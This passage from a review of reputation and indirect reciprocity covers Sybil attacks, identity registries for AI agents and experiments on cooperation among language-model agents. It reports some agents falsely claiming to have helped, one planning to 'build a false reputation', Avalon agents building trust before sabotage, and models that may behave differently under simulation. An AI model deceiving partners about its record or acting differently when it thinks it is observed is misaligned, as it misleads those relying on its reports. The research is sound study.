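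Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for all the norms that work in this way. They let judgments depend on the donor's reputation, the recipient's reputation and the donor's action. This gives eight cases to judge as good or bad, and so 256 ways of judging. A donor's choice can depend on both reputations, which gives four cases and 16 ways of acting. *Exploring norms indispensable for both emergence and maintenance of cooperation in indirect reciprocity* reports that only eight of the 4,096 combinations could keep cooperation stable. Researchers call these the leading eight.

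Glynatsi and colleagues list what the eight norms have in common. Good agents help good recipients and so stay good. Anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad. A good agent may refuse a bad one without losing its reputation, and a bad agent can recover by helping a good one. The norms differ on whether it is acceptable to help a bad recipient and on what two bad agents should do when they meet.

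Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, studied groups of more than two agents who choose whether to contribute to a shared pool. Under the most robust norms for groups of three, an agent with a good reputation contributed if both others had good reputations and withheld if exactly one had a bad reputation. Twelve of these 128 norms had a tipping point. If too few agents started with good reputations, the population moved towards a state in which almost everyone had a bad one. Ohtsuki and Iwasa's model for pairs has no such tipping point, since a given norm leads to the same level of good reputations wherever the population starts.

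### When agents disagree about who is good

Ohtsuki and Iwasa's results for the leading eight assume that all agents agree on each agent's reputation. Suppose A mistakenly believes B is bad, while the others know B is good. A refuses to help B and considers the refusal justified. The others see A refuse a good agent and mark A as bad. When one of them later refuses to help A, any agent that still thinks well of A will condemn that refusal. One error has now damaged several reputations, although every agent applied the norm correctly.

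A simplified calculation shows how quickly bad ratings can spread under stern judging. A donor helps recipients it thinks are good and refuses those it thinks are bad, so an observer approves of the donor exactly when the two agree about the recipient. Suppose that agents form opinions independently and that 1 per cent of those opinions rate someone as bad. Two agents then disagree about a recipient with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, so after the next round of judgments 1.98 per cent of ratings are bad. The share rises to 3.9 per cent, then 7.5, and reaches about half after eight rounds, when a reputation carries almost no information. Under simple standing, an observer disapproves only when it thinks the recipient is good and the donor thinks the recipient is bad. This has a probability of 0.99 × 0.01, so the share of bad ratings doesn't grow.

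In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018), Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues simulated all eight norms with private opinions. Agents saw 90 per cent of interactions and misread 5 per cent of what they saw. Under stern judging, opinions did become random. Under another norm, called judging, agents ended up thinking everyone was bad.

The researchers then let each norm compete with unconditional helping and unconditional defection in populations of 50, with b = 5 and c = 1. Agents tended to copy whoever earned more. Four of the norms, including simple standing and stern judging, prevailed less than 1 per cent of the time. Only consistent standing did well, prevailing 89 per cent of the time. It resembles stern judging, except that two bad agents who meet are expected to help each other. Even when consistent standing was common, average cooperation rarely exceeded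 65 per cent. The condition q > c/b was easily met, since agents observed 90 per cent of interactions and c/b was only 0.2, so having an opinion of a partner evidently helps little when others have different opinions.

Simple standing can protect existing cooperation but is poor at restoring it, so its failure in the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues doesn't contradict the calculation above or *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022). That paper divides a population into groups that share opinions internally but not with one another. As the number of groups grows, average reputations fall and cooperation under stern judging can collapse, but simple standing resists rare defectors however many groups there are. In the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, unconditional helpers could gradually replace agents who followed simple standing, and defectors could then exploit the helpers.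 Once defectors were the majority, they gained good reputations by refusing one another, since simple standing approves of refusing a bad agent, and the norm almost never recovered.

### How gossip can help

Gossip can bring agents' opinions back into agreement. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) re-derives a model by Kawakatsu and colleagues in which agents first judge what they have seen for themselves and then exchange opinions for a certain time. Without gossip, opinions are as private as in the simulations above, while unlimited gossip leads everyone to agree, so the results for public reputations apply again. A critical amount of gossip between these extremes is just enough to stabilise cooperation.

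However, an agent that spreads a lie early and widely can bring everyone to the same false opinion. Agents can also use gossip selfishly, to praise allies or slander rivals. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* proves that public gossip can sustain cooperation among self-interested agents in a donation game with no fixed end, if they value the next round at least c/b as much as the present one. But universal defection is also an equilibrium of the same game, and the proof of cooperation assumes that recipients report truthfully.

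Agents that learn by trial and error face a further difficulty, because the reward for helping arrives late and from someone else. In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026), a learning agent joined a population that already followed a norm such as stern judging. Agents trained with four standard learning methods ended up treating every partner alike. An agent that built a model of how the others judged and acted, and used it to trace the effects of its choices, received 99 per cent of the reward that full cooperation would have brought. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) found that the distance over which agents could share opinions affected how much they cooperated. However, Wu and Silva made reputation part of each agent's reward, so the agents had a reason to protect their reputations even if nobody ever refused to help them.

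### What does an agent's reputation attach to?

The theory so far assumes that the individual who earned a reputation is the one who bears it. People can move to another town or use a false name, but they have one body and change slowly. An operator can copy an AI agent in seconds, replace its model overnight or give it a new name for free.

Copying lets an operator exploit one agent's reputation many times before losing it. Suppose again that b = 3 and c = 1, and that agents value each round at 0.9 times the round before it. A cooperating agent that both gives and receives help earns 2 per round, so its future from the next round onwards is worth 2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = 18. Refusing to help saves 1 now, so a single agent loses far more than it gains by cheating if the penalty is permanent exclusion. But if the operator runs extra copies under the same name for one round, and all of them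 refuse to help before other agents find out, each copy saves 1 while the operator still loses only the 18 that the original agent would have earned. With 19 or more copies, the operator gains more than it loses.

Retraining causes a different problem. A reputation deters cheating, but partners also use it to predict behaviour, and a record earned by one model may be a poor guide to how its replacement will behave. Affonso found that cooperation varied enormously between models, which suggests that the change could be large. A new system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, might have a similar effect. Partners could reset the record after every update, but then an operator could escape a bad record by issuing an update.

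### Cheap pseudonyms

Renaming is the simplest way to escape a bad record. The economist Eric Friedman and the computer scientist Paul Resnick analysed it in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), when online marketplaces were new. In the example above, an agent that cheats and returns under a free new name avoids the penalty of 18 and keeps the 1 it saved, if others treat newcomers well.

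The obvious defence is to treat newcomers badly, for example by not helping them in their first round. The renamed cheat then misses a benefit of 3 one round from now, which is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 today. This is more than the 1 it saved, so cheating leaves it worse off. But honest newcomers lose the same benefit, since nobody can tell them from renamed cheats. Agents with short lives lose the largest share of their gains. Ignoring discounting, an agent that exists for five rounds would gain 10 if others trusted it from the start, and it loses 3 of that. Operators often create an agent for one task and delete it afterwards, so the loss could be substantial in practice.

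Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where agents sometimes make mistakes, no other arrangement can sustain significantly more cooperation than making newcomers accept poor treatment at first. An entry fee would let others trust newcomers at once, but it would shut out those who expect to earn little. They preferred free identities that nobody can replace. A trusted body would issue each person only one per setting, using encryption so that it could not link the identity to the person. For AI agents, the body would have to decide what counts as one person. The natural choice is the operator, because if each copy of an agent received its own identity, an operator could get more identities by making more copies.

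### Sybil attacks and EigenTrust

An attacker can also use many names at once. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur considered networks that rely on several independent participants to check one another. In these networks, one attacker with enough false identities can outvote the rest. In a reputation system, the false identities can vouch for one another. For example, if ten real clients report that an agent cheated them and its operator invents fifty who praise it, 83 per cent of its reviews are positive.

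Douceur showed that an attacker can practically always pose as many participants unless a central authority certifies identities. A network could require each participant to prove that it has its own computer by solving a hard puzzle. It would have to test everyone simultaneously, because otherwise one computer could solve the puzzles for several identities one after another. Even then, an attacker with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest honest participant could maintain a hundred identities.

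EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, assumes that false identities will exist and is designed to deny them influence. Each participant divides its trust among those who have served it well. A participant's overall score is the sum of the trust it receives, weighted by the givers' own scores. Because each score depends on the others, a program recalculates them until they stop changing much. The system also assigns a fixed share of trust to a few participants chosen in advance as reliable.

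Suppose that this share is 20 per cent and that A is the only participant chosen in advance. A trusts only B. B gives 90 per cent of its trust to A and 10 per cent to a member of a ring of false identities, who trust only one another. The scores settle at about 0.47 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.15 for the whole ring. These figures are the same whether the ring has two members or two thousand, so inventing more identities does not raise the ring's total score. If B did not trust the ring at all, the ring's score would be zero.

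The example also shows that a ring can amplify the trust it receives. B's 10 per cent directly gives the ring less than 0.04, but the ring ends up with about four times that because trust keeps circulating inside it. An attacker therefore has an incentive to provide good service to a well-trusted participant for a while, then share the resulting score among its other identities. Without the 20 per cent that returns to A, the ring would eventually absorb all the trust in the system. EigenTrust thus still depends on someone choosing reliable participants, much as Douceur's result would suggest. It also requires newcomers to earn trust, because they start with a score of zero unless someone has chosen them in advance.

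### Identity and reputation registries for AI agents

Several projects now offer agents identities that others can check. Most use digital signatures, where an agent signs its messages with a secret key and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who sent them. This prevents others from impersonating the agent, but it doesn't stop its operator from creating another key.

ERC-8004, a standard that developers proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in August 2025, comes closest to a public reputation system for agents. One registry gives each agent a numbered token that links to a description of its services. A second records feedback from clients, and a third records checks by independent validators. Owners cannot post feedback on an agent from the account that owns it, but they can from another account. ERC-8004 warns that false clients may inflate scores, and leaves others to decide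 which clients to trust, perhaps with a method like EigenTrust. Owners can also sell an agent's token, and the buyer acquires the agent's record even if they plan to run a different model.

Other schemes tie an agent more closely to someone who can answer for it. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID lists agents in a company's directory, alongside its employees, so that administrators can control what each one may access. The Agent Name Service, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025, puts the provider and version number into an agent's name, so a partner can see when the agent has changed and whether the same provider is still responsible. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose giving each running instance of a system, such as a single conversation, an ID linked to information about the system.

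These choices matter because a penalty deters only if it reaches whoever can change the behaviour. An instance that ends tomorrow has little to lose, but its operator may have a lot. Attaching reputation to operators removes most of the advantage of copying and renaming agents. It works less well if operators can cheaply set up new companies, and it requires them to give up some privacy. A record for each version would help partners predict what the agent will do, so a good registry would probably keep records for both operators and versions.

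### Could agents read each other's code instead?

Reputation substitutes for knowing what a partner will do. Two programs might learn this directly by reading each other's code. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it chooses. In a single round of the donation game, for example, a program could cooperate if the other program is identical to it and defect otherwise.

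If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. A player who switches to any other program makes the opponent defect and gets at most 0. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even when the players meet only once and have no reputations. This works because each player commits to a program before the game and the other side can see that commitment.

Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are fragile, since one extra space in either program would make both defect. Barasz and colleagues (2014) designed a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two programs of this kind cooperate even if their code differs. Oesterheld (2019) proposed a simpler program, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. The opponent may also run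 a simulation, but the chain of simulations ends as soon as one program cooperates outright.

If an opponent cooperates with probability p, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. The opponent's expected payoff is bε + p(b(1 − ε) − c), which increases with p as long as ε < 1 − c/b. At b = 3 and c = 1, this holds for any ε below 2/3. With ε = 0.05, an opponent that always defects gets 0.15, while one that always cooperates gets 2. When two such programs play each other, the chain averages 20 runs.

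Running a short program twenty times takes almost no time or money, but each of twenty runs of a language-model agent might take minutes and cost money. Reading the agent's code would reveal little, because its behaviour depends mainly on its instructions, its memory and billions of learned numbers that nobody can yet interpret well enough to prove how it will act. Both inspecting and simulating the agent require access to this material, but developers of the leading models keep the numbers secret, and users have good reasons to hide their instructions from the other side of a negotiation. A model may also behave differently if its input suggests that it is in a simulation rather than a real deal.

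Even with full access to a program, others would still need proof that it is the one running. Special hardware can certify which program a computer has loaded, and this could work for small components, such as one that holds a payment until both sides deliver. For a whole agent, the certificate would also have to cover everything the agent reads afterwards, because a new message from its operator could change its behaviour without changing its code.

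## Do language-model agents use gossip and reputation in experiments?

A model that can explain how reputation works may still ignore reputation when its own resources are at stake. Vallinder and Hughes tested whether agents would learn to use one another's records by having groups of 12 play a donation game. Each agent began with 10 units. In every round, half the agents chose how much to give, and each recipient got double what its donor gave. No two agents met twice, so none could repay a favour directly, and none knew the game would end after 12 rounds. A donor could see what share of its units the recipient had given away when it was last a donor, what share the recipient's partner in that round had given the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.

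After the game, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the next generation began. Over ten generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous and therefore richer, GPT-4o agents became less generous, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little. In sample strategies from the first and last generations, the opening donation rose from 40 to 62 per cent for Claude and fell from 20 to 6 per cent for GPT-4o.

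Results also differed between runs of the same model. Cooperation grew in three of Claude's five runs, and in those the first generation gave away at least 50 per cent on average. The other two began at 44 and 47 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that initial cooperation must reach a threshold before it can grow, much as indirect reciprocity needs a certain share of discriminators before it can spread, but five runs are too few to establish this.

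Reputation probably explains only part of Claude's success. Richer agents survived, so stingy agents should have taken over unless others gave them less. Vallinder and Hughes found that selection favoured more generous agents in six generations of Claude's best run, compared with two in GPT-4o's, which suggests that Claude's strategies rewarded giving. But new Claude agents also tended to be more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents tended to be less generous, which may reflect the models' training rather than any agent's reputation. Claude's gains shrank when donors could see only one round back. This may be because donors knew less about each recipient's reputation, or because they had less evidence of how much agents usually give.

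In one variant, donors could punish recipients by spending units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini agents did this in 14 per cent of encounters and ended up much poorer, whereas Claude agents did it in 0.06 per cent and ended up richer than without the option. Claude agents punished so rarely that their gain must have come from the threat of punishment or from chance differences between runs.

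### Gossip instead of an official record

Vallinder and Hughes gave every donor an accurate record, but in ALIGN, the system Zhu and colleagues built for *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, agents learn about strangers only from what other agents say. In its main test, nine agents have 36 meetings, one for each possible pair. In each meeting, one agent decides whether to give up 1 unit so that the other receives 5.

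Before choosing, the donor reads the rules, its own past experience, both agents' holdings, a public log of every message, and a warning that the recipient will publish a permanent message about what it does. The recipient then picks one of five tones (praise, neutral, mockery, complaint or harsh criticism) and posts up to 150 words. Later donors who meet the same agent can read what others wrote about it and refuse to help. A defector is shut out only when enough donors refuse. The researchers planted one agent, Max, that always defected. A recipient running on DeepSeek's reasoning model wrote that Max's "repeated defection, including in this round, undermines trust", and the others helped such an agent less and less as reports accumulated.

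The table shows how often donors helped, as a percentage. In the "endless" games, agents believed that play would go on indefinitely, but the researchers stopped it after 36 meetings.

| Model | Endless, no gossip | Endless, gossip | Known end, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chat models** | | | |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 0 | 94 | 0 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 |
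| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 |
| **Reasoning models** | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 0 |

In theory, helping can benefit the helper only in the middle column, and the reasoning models helped almost nowhere else. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models follow incentives, while chat models often cooperate when it doesn't benefit them. In this table, the evidence for that conclusion about chat models comes mostly from GPT-4o Mini. DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved almost identically with thinking on and off.

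A further test supports the claim better. The researchers told agents to value each round at a tenth of the one before, so a benefit of 5 in the next round was worth 0.5 in the current one, less than the cost of helping. The four chat models still helped in 24 to 100 per cent of meetings. Three of the four reasoning models helped in 4 per cent or fewer, but the fourth, Kimi-K2, helped in 52 per cent. The researchers told all these agents to maximise their own payoff, and the prompts in the main runs apparently also named backward induction as the method for a game with a known end. The results therefore show that some models can follow incentives when told to, while others fail to even then.

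Gossip also helped in a simulated market, where six sellers chose the quality of their goods and six buyers posted reviews. With DeepSeek's reasoning model, sellers offered high-quality goods 11 per cent of the time without reviews and 99 per cent with them. With GPT-4o Mini, the share rose only from zero to 13 per cent.

### False gossip and yes-or-no ratings

To test ALIGN against lies, the researchers added two attackers who always defected, praised each other and accused honest agents of defecting. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, because they could compare the reports with their own experience and discount those that didn't match. A Sybil attack would be a harder test than two liars.

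Some agents spread false gossip even without an attacker. One running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused to help, and one running on Qwen3 condemned a donor who had helped. These look like mistakes, since neither agent had an obvious reason to lie. Despite them, agents still cooperated at the levels shown in the table.

The researchers also replaced the messages with a 1 or 0. When the agents were not told what the numbers meant, o4-mini's rate of helping fell from 98 to 20 per cent. It recovered to 99 per cent once all agents knew that 1 meant approval. Even then, four other models helped less often than they had with full messages, including Qwen3, which helped in 36 per cent of meetings instead of 69. Zhu and colleagues infer that ratings cannot fully replace language, but each figure comes from five runs, and none of the four gaps is much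 larger than its margin of error. There is clearer evidence that agents must share an understanding of what a signal means. Words such as "criticism" already have a shared meaning in human text, and the researchers accept that ALIGN's cooperation may partly depend on this.

### Choosing whom to deal with

People also respond to a bad reputation by choosing other partners. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave agents this option in a system called RepuNet. They ran 20 GPT-4o mini agents, instructing some to care about the group and others to look after themselves.

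After each encounter, an agent writes a short verdict on its partner and gives a score from −1 to 1. It does the same for its own standing with others. It then decides whether to keep the partner as a future contact and, if the encounter pleased or annoyed it, whether to gossip. Agents that hear the gossip update their own verdicts and may drop the agent it was about. Every step uses language-model prompts, with no fixed formula for calculating reputation.

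The agents faced a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game in which one agent could break its promise to share the proceeds. The researchers removed parts of the system in turn and measured the cooperation rate in the last five rounds.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93 | 85 | 98 |
| No gossip | 90 | 81 | 96 |
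| Gossip, but no reputations | 46 | 29 | 26 |
| Neither | 9 | 19 | 17 |

Cooperators gathered in dense clusters and cut off defectors. Every version included the public-spirited agents, so they alone cannot explain the differences. Gossip added little, perhaps because RepuNet's agents could judge partners first-hand and stay with the good ones. In ALIGN, by contrast, no pair met twice, so gossip was a donor's only source of information about its partner.

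The RepuNet agents' gossip also worked poorly as a warning, because about 90 per cent of it was positive in the energy-saving game. Ren and colleagues contrast this with human gossip. Training that rewards a pleasant manner is a plausible cause, and the chat models in ALIGN's donation game likewise responded to defection mainly with neutral comments. However, RepuNet's main results come from a single small model.

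### Agents that learn by trial and error

Reinforcement-learning agents start with random behaviour and repeat what brings them reward. They are not trained on human text, so they cannot have inherited ideas about reputation. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva trained 15 of them on a prisoner's dilemma in groups of five that changed every round. Without reputations, the agents learned to defect. With reputations, they cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds, however widely their opinions spread. Each agent saw four others act in every round, so it needed little second-hand information.

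How widely gossip spread mattered more in Harvest, a game in which ten agents gather apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes another agent. Apples stop growing back in any patch the agents strip bare. Agents without reputations collected about 50 apples each, while those with reputations collected more than 110. Sharing opinions across the whole population led to the largest harvest but a less equal division of it, possibly because agents with a bad reputation became targets everywhere. Sharing opinions only with neighbours kept most of the gain without the added inequality.

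The bonus that Wu and Silva gave for a good reputation could by itself explain the cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting earns 1 extra point per round, but the bonus runs from −1 to 1, so an agent surrounded by cooperators can lose up to 2 points per round by becoming a known defector. The researchers also fixed the rules by which agents judged one another and assumed that all gossip was truthful.

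In 2025, Tianyu Ren and colleagues proposed LR2, a method that lets agents learn how to judge others. Lin and colleagues point out that LR2 also adjusts each agent's reward according to that agent's reputation. Their own learner, in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, received only the payoffs of the donation game. In their tests, LR2 was one of the methods that ended up treating every partner alike.

In the hardest of these tests, the learner met one agent that always defected and another that helped more when both its own reputation and its partner's were good. To do well, the learner had to help the second agent and also praise it. Nobody told the learner which signals counted as praise, so it had to infer this from others' responses. It succeeded when the same agents met repeatedly, earning 99 per cent of what full cooperation would have brought. When each pair met only once, it earned 79 per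 cent. It still chose carefully whom to help, but it sent the same signal about everyone.

The agent also learned to act in its own interest. In a prisoner's dilemma against two agents that followed stern judging, it took advantage of partners in good standing. The other agents never changed their rules, so the experiment shows that one newcomer can learn to use an existing reputation system, which is easier than a whole population creating one. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which learning agents could not learn to cooperate from scratch unless the researchers added agents with fixed strategies or gave a bonus.

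### Reputation without a reputation system

In all these experiments, researchers built the records, ratings or gossip into the game. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) instead used the board game Avalon, which has no reputation scores. Two of the five players are secretly evil. A leader proposes a team for each mission, everyone votes on it, and an evil player on the team can sabotage the mission. Five GPT-5.1 agents called Alice, Bob, Charlie, Diana and Eve played 50 games in a row, with new random roles each game.

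The reputations were partly a product of the experiment's design. After each game, the agents learned everyone's role and had to write an observation about every other player, and they received these notes before the next game. They were not instructed, however, to choose teams by past conduct.

The agents referred to earlier games 105 times in their discussions. After 20 games, Alice and Diana had collected the most favourable descriptions, and Bob and Eve the fewest. Over the next 30 games, Alice and Diana joined approved teams 46 per cent more often than Bob and Eve (150 times against 103). The difference was still 38 per cent when Ellawela left out leaders who had picked themselves. However, agents may simply favour certain names, and Ellawela did not compare these choices with those of agents without memory.

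If reputation did cause the difference, it is hard to see how it helped the agents. They all ran on the same model and their roles were random, so having been good in past games did not predict a player's role in the next one. The agents may have copied a habit that makes sense among people, who often differ in playing style. Some of them noticed the problem. In game 35, Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

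Ellawela also found that agents called the same player "straightforward" far more often after it had played a good role than after it had played an evil one (27 times versus none for Bob). The agents wrote these descriptions after learning the roles, so this is weak evidence that they could read one another's behaviour. In a separate set of games with five to ten players, evil teams won 40 of 60 games with memory and 48 of 60 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

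### Do agents protect their own reputations?

An agent could do well in most of these games by reading other agents' records and never considering its own. ALIGN's results help to show whether agents also consider their own reputations. With thinking on, DeepSeek-V3.1 never helped in the endless game without gossip and always helped with it. It helped even in the first meetings, when the log was still empty and a donor knew nothing about its partner, so it must have been responding to what others would say about it. Its written reasons are consistent with this. One donor explained that defecting "leads to a bad reputation" and so to less help later.

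The same comparison also tests whether agents behave better when their peers observe them. Most did, but usually only when it could benefit them. In the game with a known end, five of the eight models never helped, even though recipients published reports there too. LLaMA 4 Maverick was an exception, as it never helped in that game without gossip but helped in 54 per cent of meetings with it, which looks more like a habit than a calculation. None of the agents had to work out that they had a reputation, because they were told in their prompts that the reports would be public and permanent.

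Agents can also protect their reputations by lying. In one version of ALIGN, donors could publish their own accounts of what they had done. The best reasoning models behaved much as before. DeepSeek's model helped and told the truth every time, and o4-mini helped in 94 per cent of meetings and was honest in 97 per cent. Qwen3 stopped helping and reported its actions truthfully only 36 per cent of the time. LLaMA 4 Maverick helped in 15 per cent of meetings, down from 94. It was also honest in 15 per cent, as would be expected if it always claimed to have helped. A Qwen3 donor wrote that it would "attempt to build a false reputation", although it expected the recipient to contradict it. The strategy failed because Qwen3's agents all refused to help one another and earned nothing.

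In Ellawela's Avalon games, evil players using GPT-5.1 at medium or high reasoning effort often built trust by letting early missions succeed, then sabotaged a later one. They did this in 9 of 12 games, compared with none of the six matching games at low effort and about 36 per cent of a larger set of low-effort games. Their prompt told them to appear trustworthy, but they chose when to sabotage. Although the samples are small, the tactic matters to anyone who relies on an agent's record, because an agent with an accurate record of cooperation may still betray others once it has enough to gain.

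## Do artificial agents favour members of their own group?

An agent that knows nothing of a stranger's reputation, meaning its record of past behaviour, can still judge it by the group it belongs to. In-group bias means treating members of one's own group better than outsiders only because of their membership. Psychologists isolate this bias by creating meaningless groups.

### The minimal group experiment

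In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, the psychologists Tajfel, Billig, Bundy and Flament (1971) divided schoolboys into groups on trivial grounds. In one version, the boys estimated numbers of dots, and the experimenters told each boy he was an "overestimator" or an "underestimator", regardless of his estimates (Hornsey, 2008). In another, the groups supposedly reflected a preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each boy then divided points worth money between two anonymous boys, and never gave any to himself.

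He did this by choosing one box from a row of 13, called a matrix. The table shows four boxes from an example row. Each step to the right in this row adds 1 point for the in-group member and 2 for the outsider.

| | Box 1 | Box 6 | Box 7 | Box 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Own group's member** | 7 | 12 | 13 | 19 |
| **Other group's member** | 1 | 11 | 13 | 25 |
| **Own group's lead** | 6 | 1 | 0 | −6 |
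| **Total** | 8 | 23 | 26 | 44 |

A boy who wanted the most points for his own group would choose box 13, even though the outsider gets more there, and so would a boy who wanted the largest total. Box 7 is the fair choice. Box 1 gives the in-group its largest lead, but its member gets 12 points fewer than the 19 he would get in box 13. Box 6 favours the in-group slightly, and its member still gets 7 points fewer than in box 13. In other rows, the box that gives the in-group the most points is not the one with the largest total.

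The boys gave more to their own group. The total given to both groups had little effect on their choices, and their own group's gain had some. The clearest influence was the wish to put their group ahead of the other, even when that meant their own group received less.

Tajfel and Turner (1979) stressed that people favoured their own group even without any conflict between the groups. In Muzafer Sherif's earlier studies, by contrast, boys at a holiday camp had competed in contests that one side had to lose. Tajfel and Turner argued that people value themselves partly through their groups and so want those groups to compare well. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues later gave a more strategic explanation, that people favour their own group because they expect its members to favour them. They found that the bias largely disappeared when participants knew that nobody else's choices would affect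 their own earnings.

### When does favouring one's group pay?

Tag-based models show when such favouritism can spread among agents that have no self-esteem. A tag is a visible mark with no inherent meaning, such as a colour. In an influential 2001 model by Rick Riolo, Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod, each agent had a number between 0 and 1 as its tag and helped any partner whose tag was close enough to its own. Agents met at random and kept no records, and the more successful ones left more offspring. When helpers gave up a tenth of what recipients gained, agents helped in about three-quarters of meetings.

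Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt objected that these agents had no way to refuse a partner with an identical tag. Once they allowed refusals, cooperation collapsed. The donation game shows why. Let p be the chance that a partner with the same tag helps, written p_H for an agent that helps its own tag and p_C for a cheat that wears the tag but never helps. The helper earns b × p_H − c per meeting and the cheat earns b × p_C, so helping does better only if

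p_H − p_C > c/b.

If agents with the same tag meet at random, helpers and cheats are equally likely to meet a helper, and a cheat always earns c more than a helper. Helpers therefore need to meet other helpers more often than cheats do. For example, with b = 3 and c = 1, a helper with a 0.8 chance of meeting another helper earns 1.4, while a cheat with a 0.4 chance of meeting one earns 1.2.

In a 2006 model by Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod, agents lived on a grid, had one of four colours and placed their offspring next to themselves. Neighbours of the same colour were therefore often relatives with the same strategy, which made colour an informative tag. About three-quarters of the agents ended up helping their own colour and refusing to help the others. For AI agents, the name of the underlying model could be an informative tag, because copies of one model tend to behave alike, but not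 if any operator could fake it.

Miletitch and Raviv (2026), in *Emergent in-group bias*, produced favouritism without tags. Swarm robots usually treat one another as interchangeable, but these robots remembered each partner and became more or less willing to interact with it depending on their past interactions. As the robots foraged and played a communication game, they came to favour an in-group. This happened across different memory sizes, group sizes and distributions of resources.

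The robots had no human text to copy, so in-group bias can arise without it. But they favoured partners they had dealt with before, whereas the boys in Tajfel's experiments favoured strangers who shared their group label. The robot experiment is therefore a better explanation of how cliques can form than of loyalty to a label.

### "We are" and "They are"

Language models learn from text in which people often praise "us" and complain about "them". Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models each write 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are". A separate program classed each sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

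The researchers could prompt 56 of the models with just the two opening words, "We are" or "They are". The odds of a positive sentence were 93 per cent higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115 per cent higher after "They are". Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 93 per cent increase would turn a 40 per cent chance into about 56 per cent. Human sentences from four collections of web text showed the same pattern, with increases of 68 and 70 per cent. Most of the models did not differ significantly from the human average.

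Hu and colleagues then trained some older models further on posts by US Republicans and Democrats, and the two figures for these models rose from 86 and 83 per cent to 361 and 550. They repeated the training on a small version of GPT-2 after deleting sentences from the posts. Deleting half of the positive sentences about "us", or half of the negative ones about "them", made little difference. Deleting all of both left the bias close to or below its level before the partisan training, and the favouritism towards "us" almost vanished. This is direct evidence that the bias comes from text, although the researchers deleted sentences only from the added posts and not from GPT-2's original training data.

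Models trained to follow instructions or satisfy users tended to show less bias, but the comparison is rough because most of them needed a longer prompt. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2026) found similar asymmetries in Chinese, where instruction training often narrowed the sentiment gap but had less effect on the gap in toxic language.

Sentence completion is an indirect test of how an agent behaves. The "we" in these sentences refers to whoever might plausibly have written them. One of GPT-2's examples, about "a group of talented young people", sounds like a company's website, where companies usually describe themselves favourably. The models also had no one to treat well or badly.

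### Kappas and Tilons

Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, ran simulations with 20 agents each, ten labelled Kappa and ten labelled Tilon. Every turn, one agent met a partner and could compliment it, cooperate with it, offer it an alliance, criticise it, gossip to it about someone else or stay neutral. Fixed rules then updated how much the agents trusted each other, on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a compliment raised trust by 0.15 on both sides, and a neutral response changed nothing. Agents saw their own trust scores before acting.

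Lee used six model families, all small by current standards, and ran each one 20 times for 500 turns under three conditions. Agents could not see their partner's label in the first condition but could in the other two. The third condition also made cooperation scarce by letting each agent cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its own turns.

The trust gap in the table is an agent's average trust in its own group minus its average trust in the other. The clustering score shows whether pairs with high mutual trust tended to share a label, with 1 meaning that all of them did. Lee's simulation picked partners at random, so the results show only how agents treated their partners, not which partners they would have chosen.

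| Model family | Trust gap, labels visible | Trust gap, visible and scarce | Clustering, labels hidden | Clustering, labels visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.100 | 0.062 | −0.053 | 0.093 |
| Falcon | 0.046 | 0.043 | −0.070 | 0.083 |
| Mistral | 0.038 | 0.013 | −0.048 | −0.012 |
| LLaMA | 0.033 | 0.009 | −0.048 | −0.021 |
| Gemma | 0.033 | 0.031 | −0.049 | −0.006 |
| OLMo | 0.014 | 0.000 | −0.052 | −0.042 |

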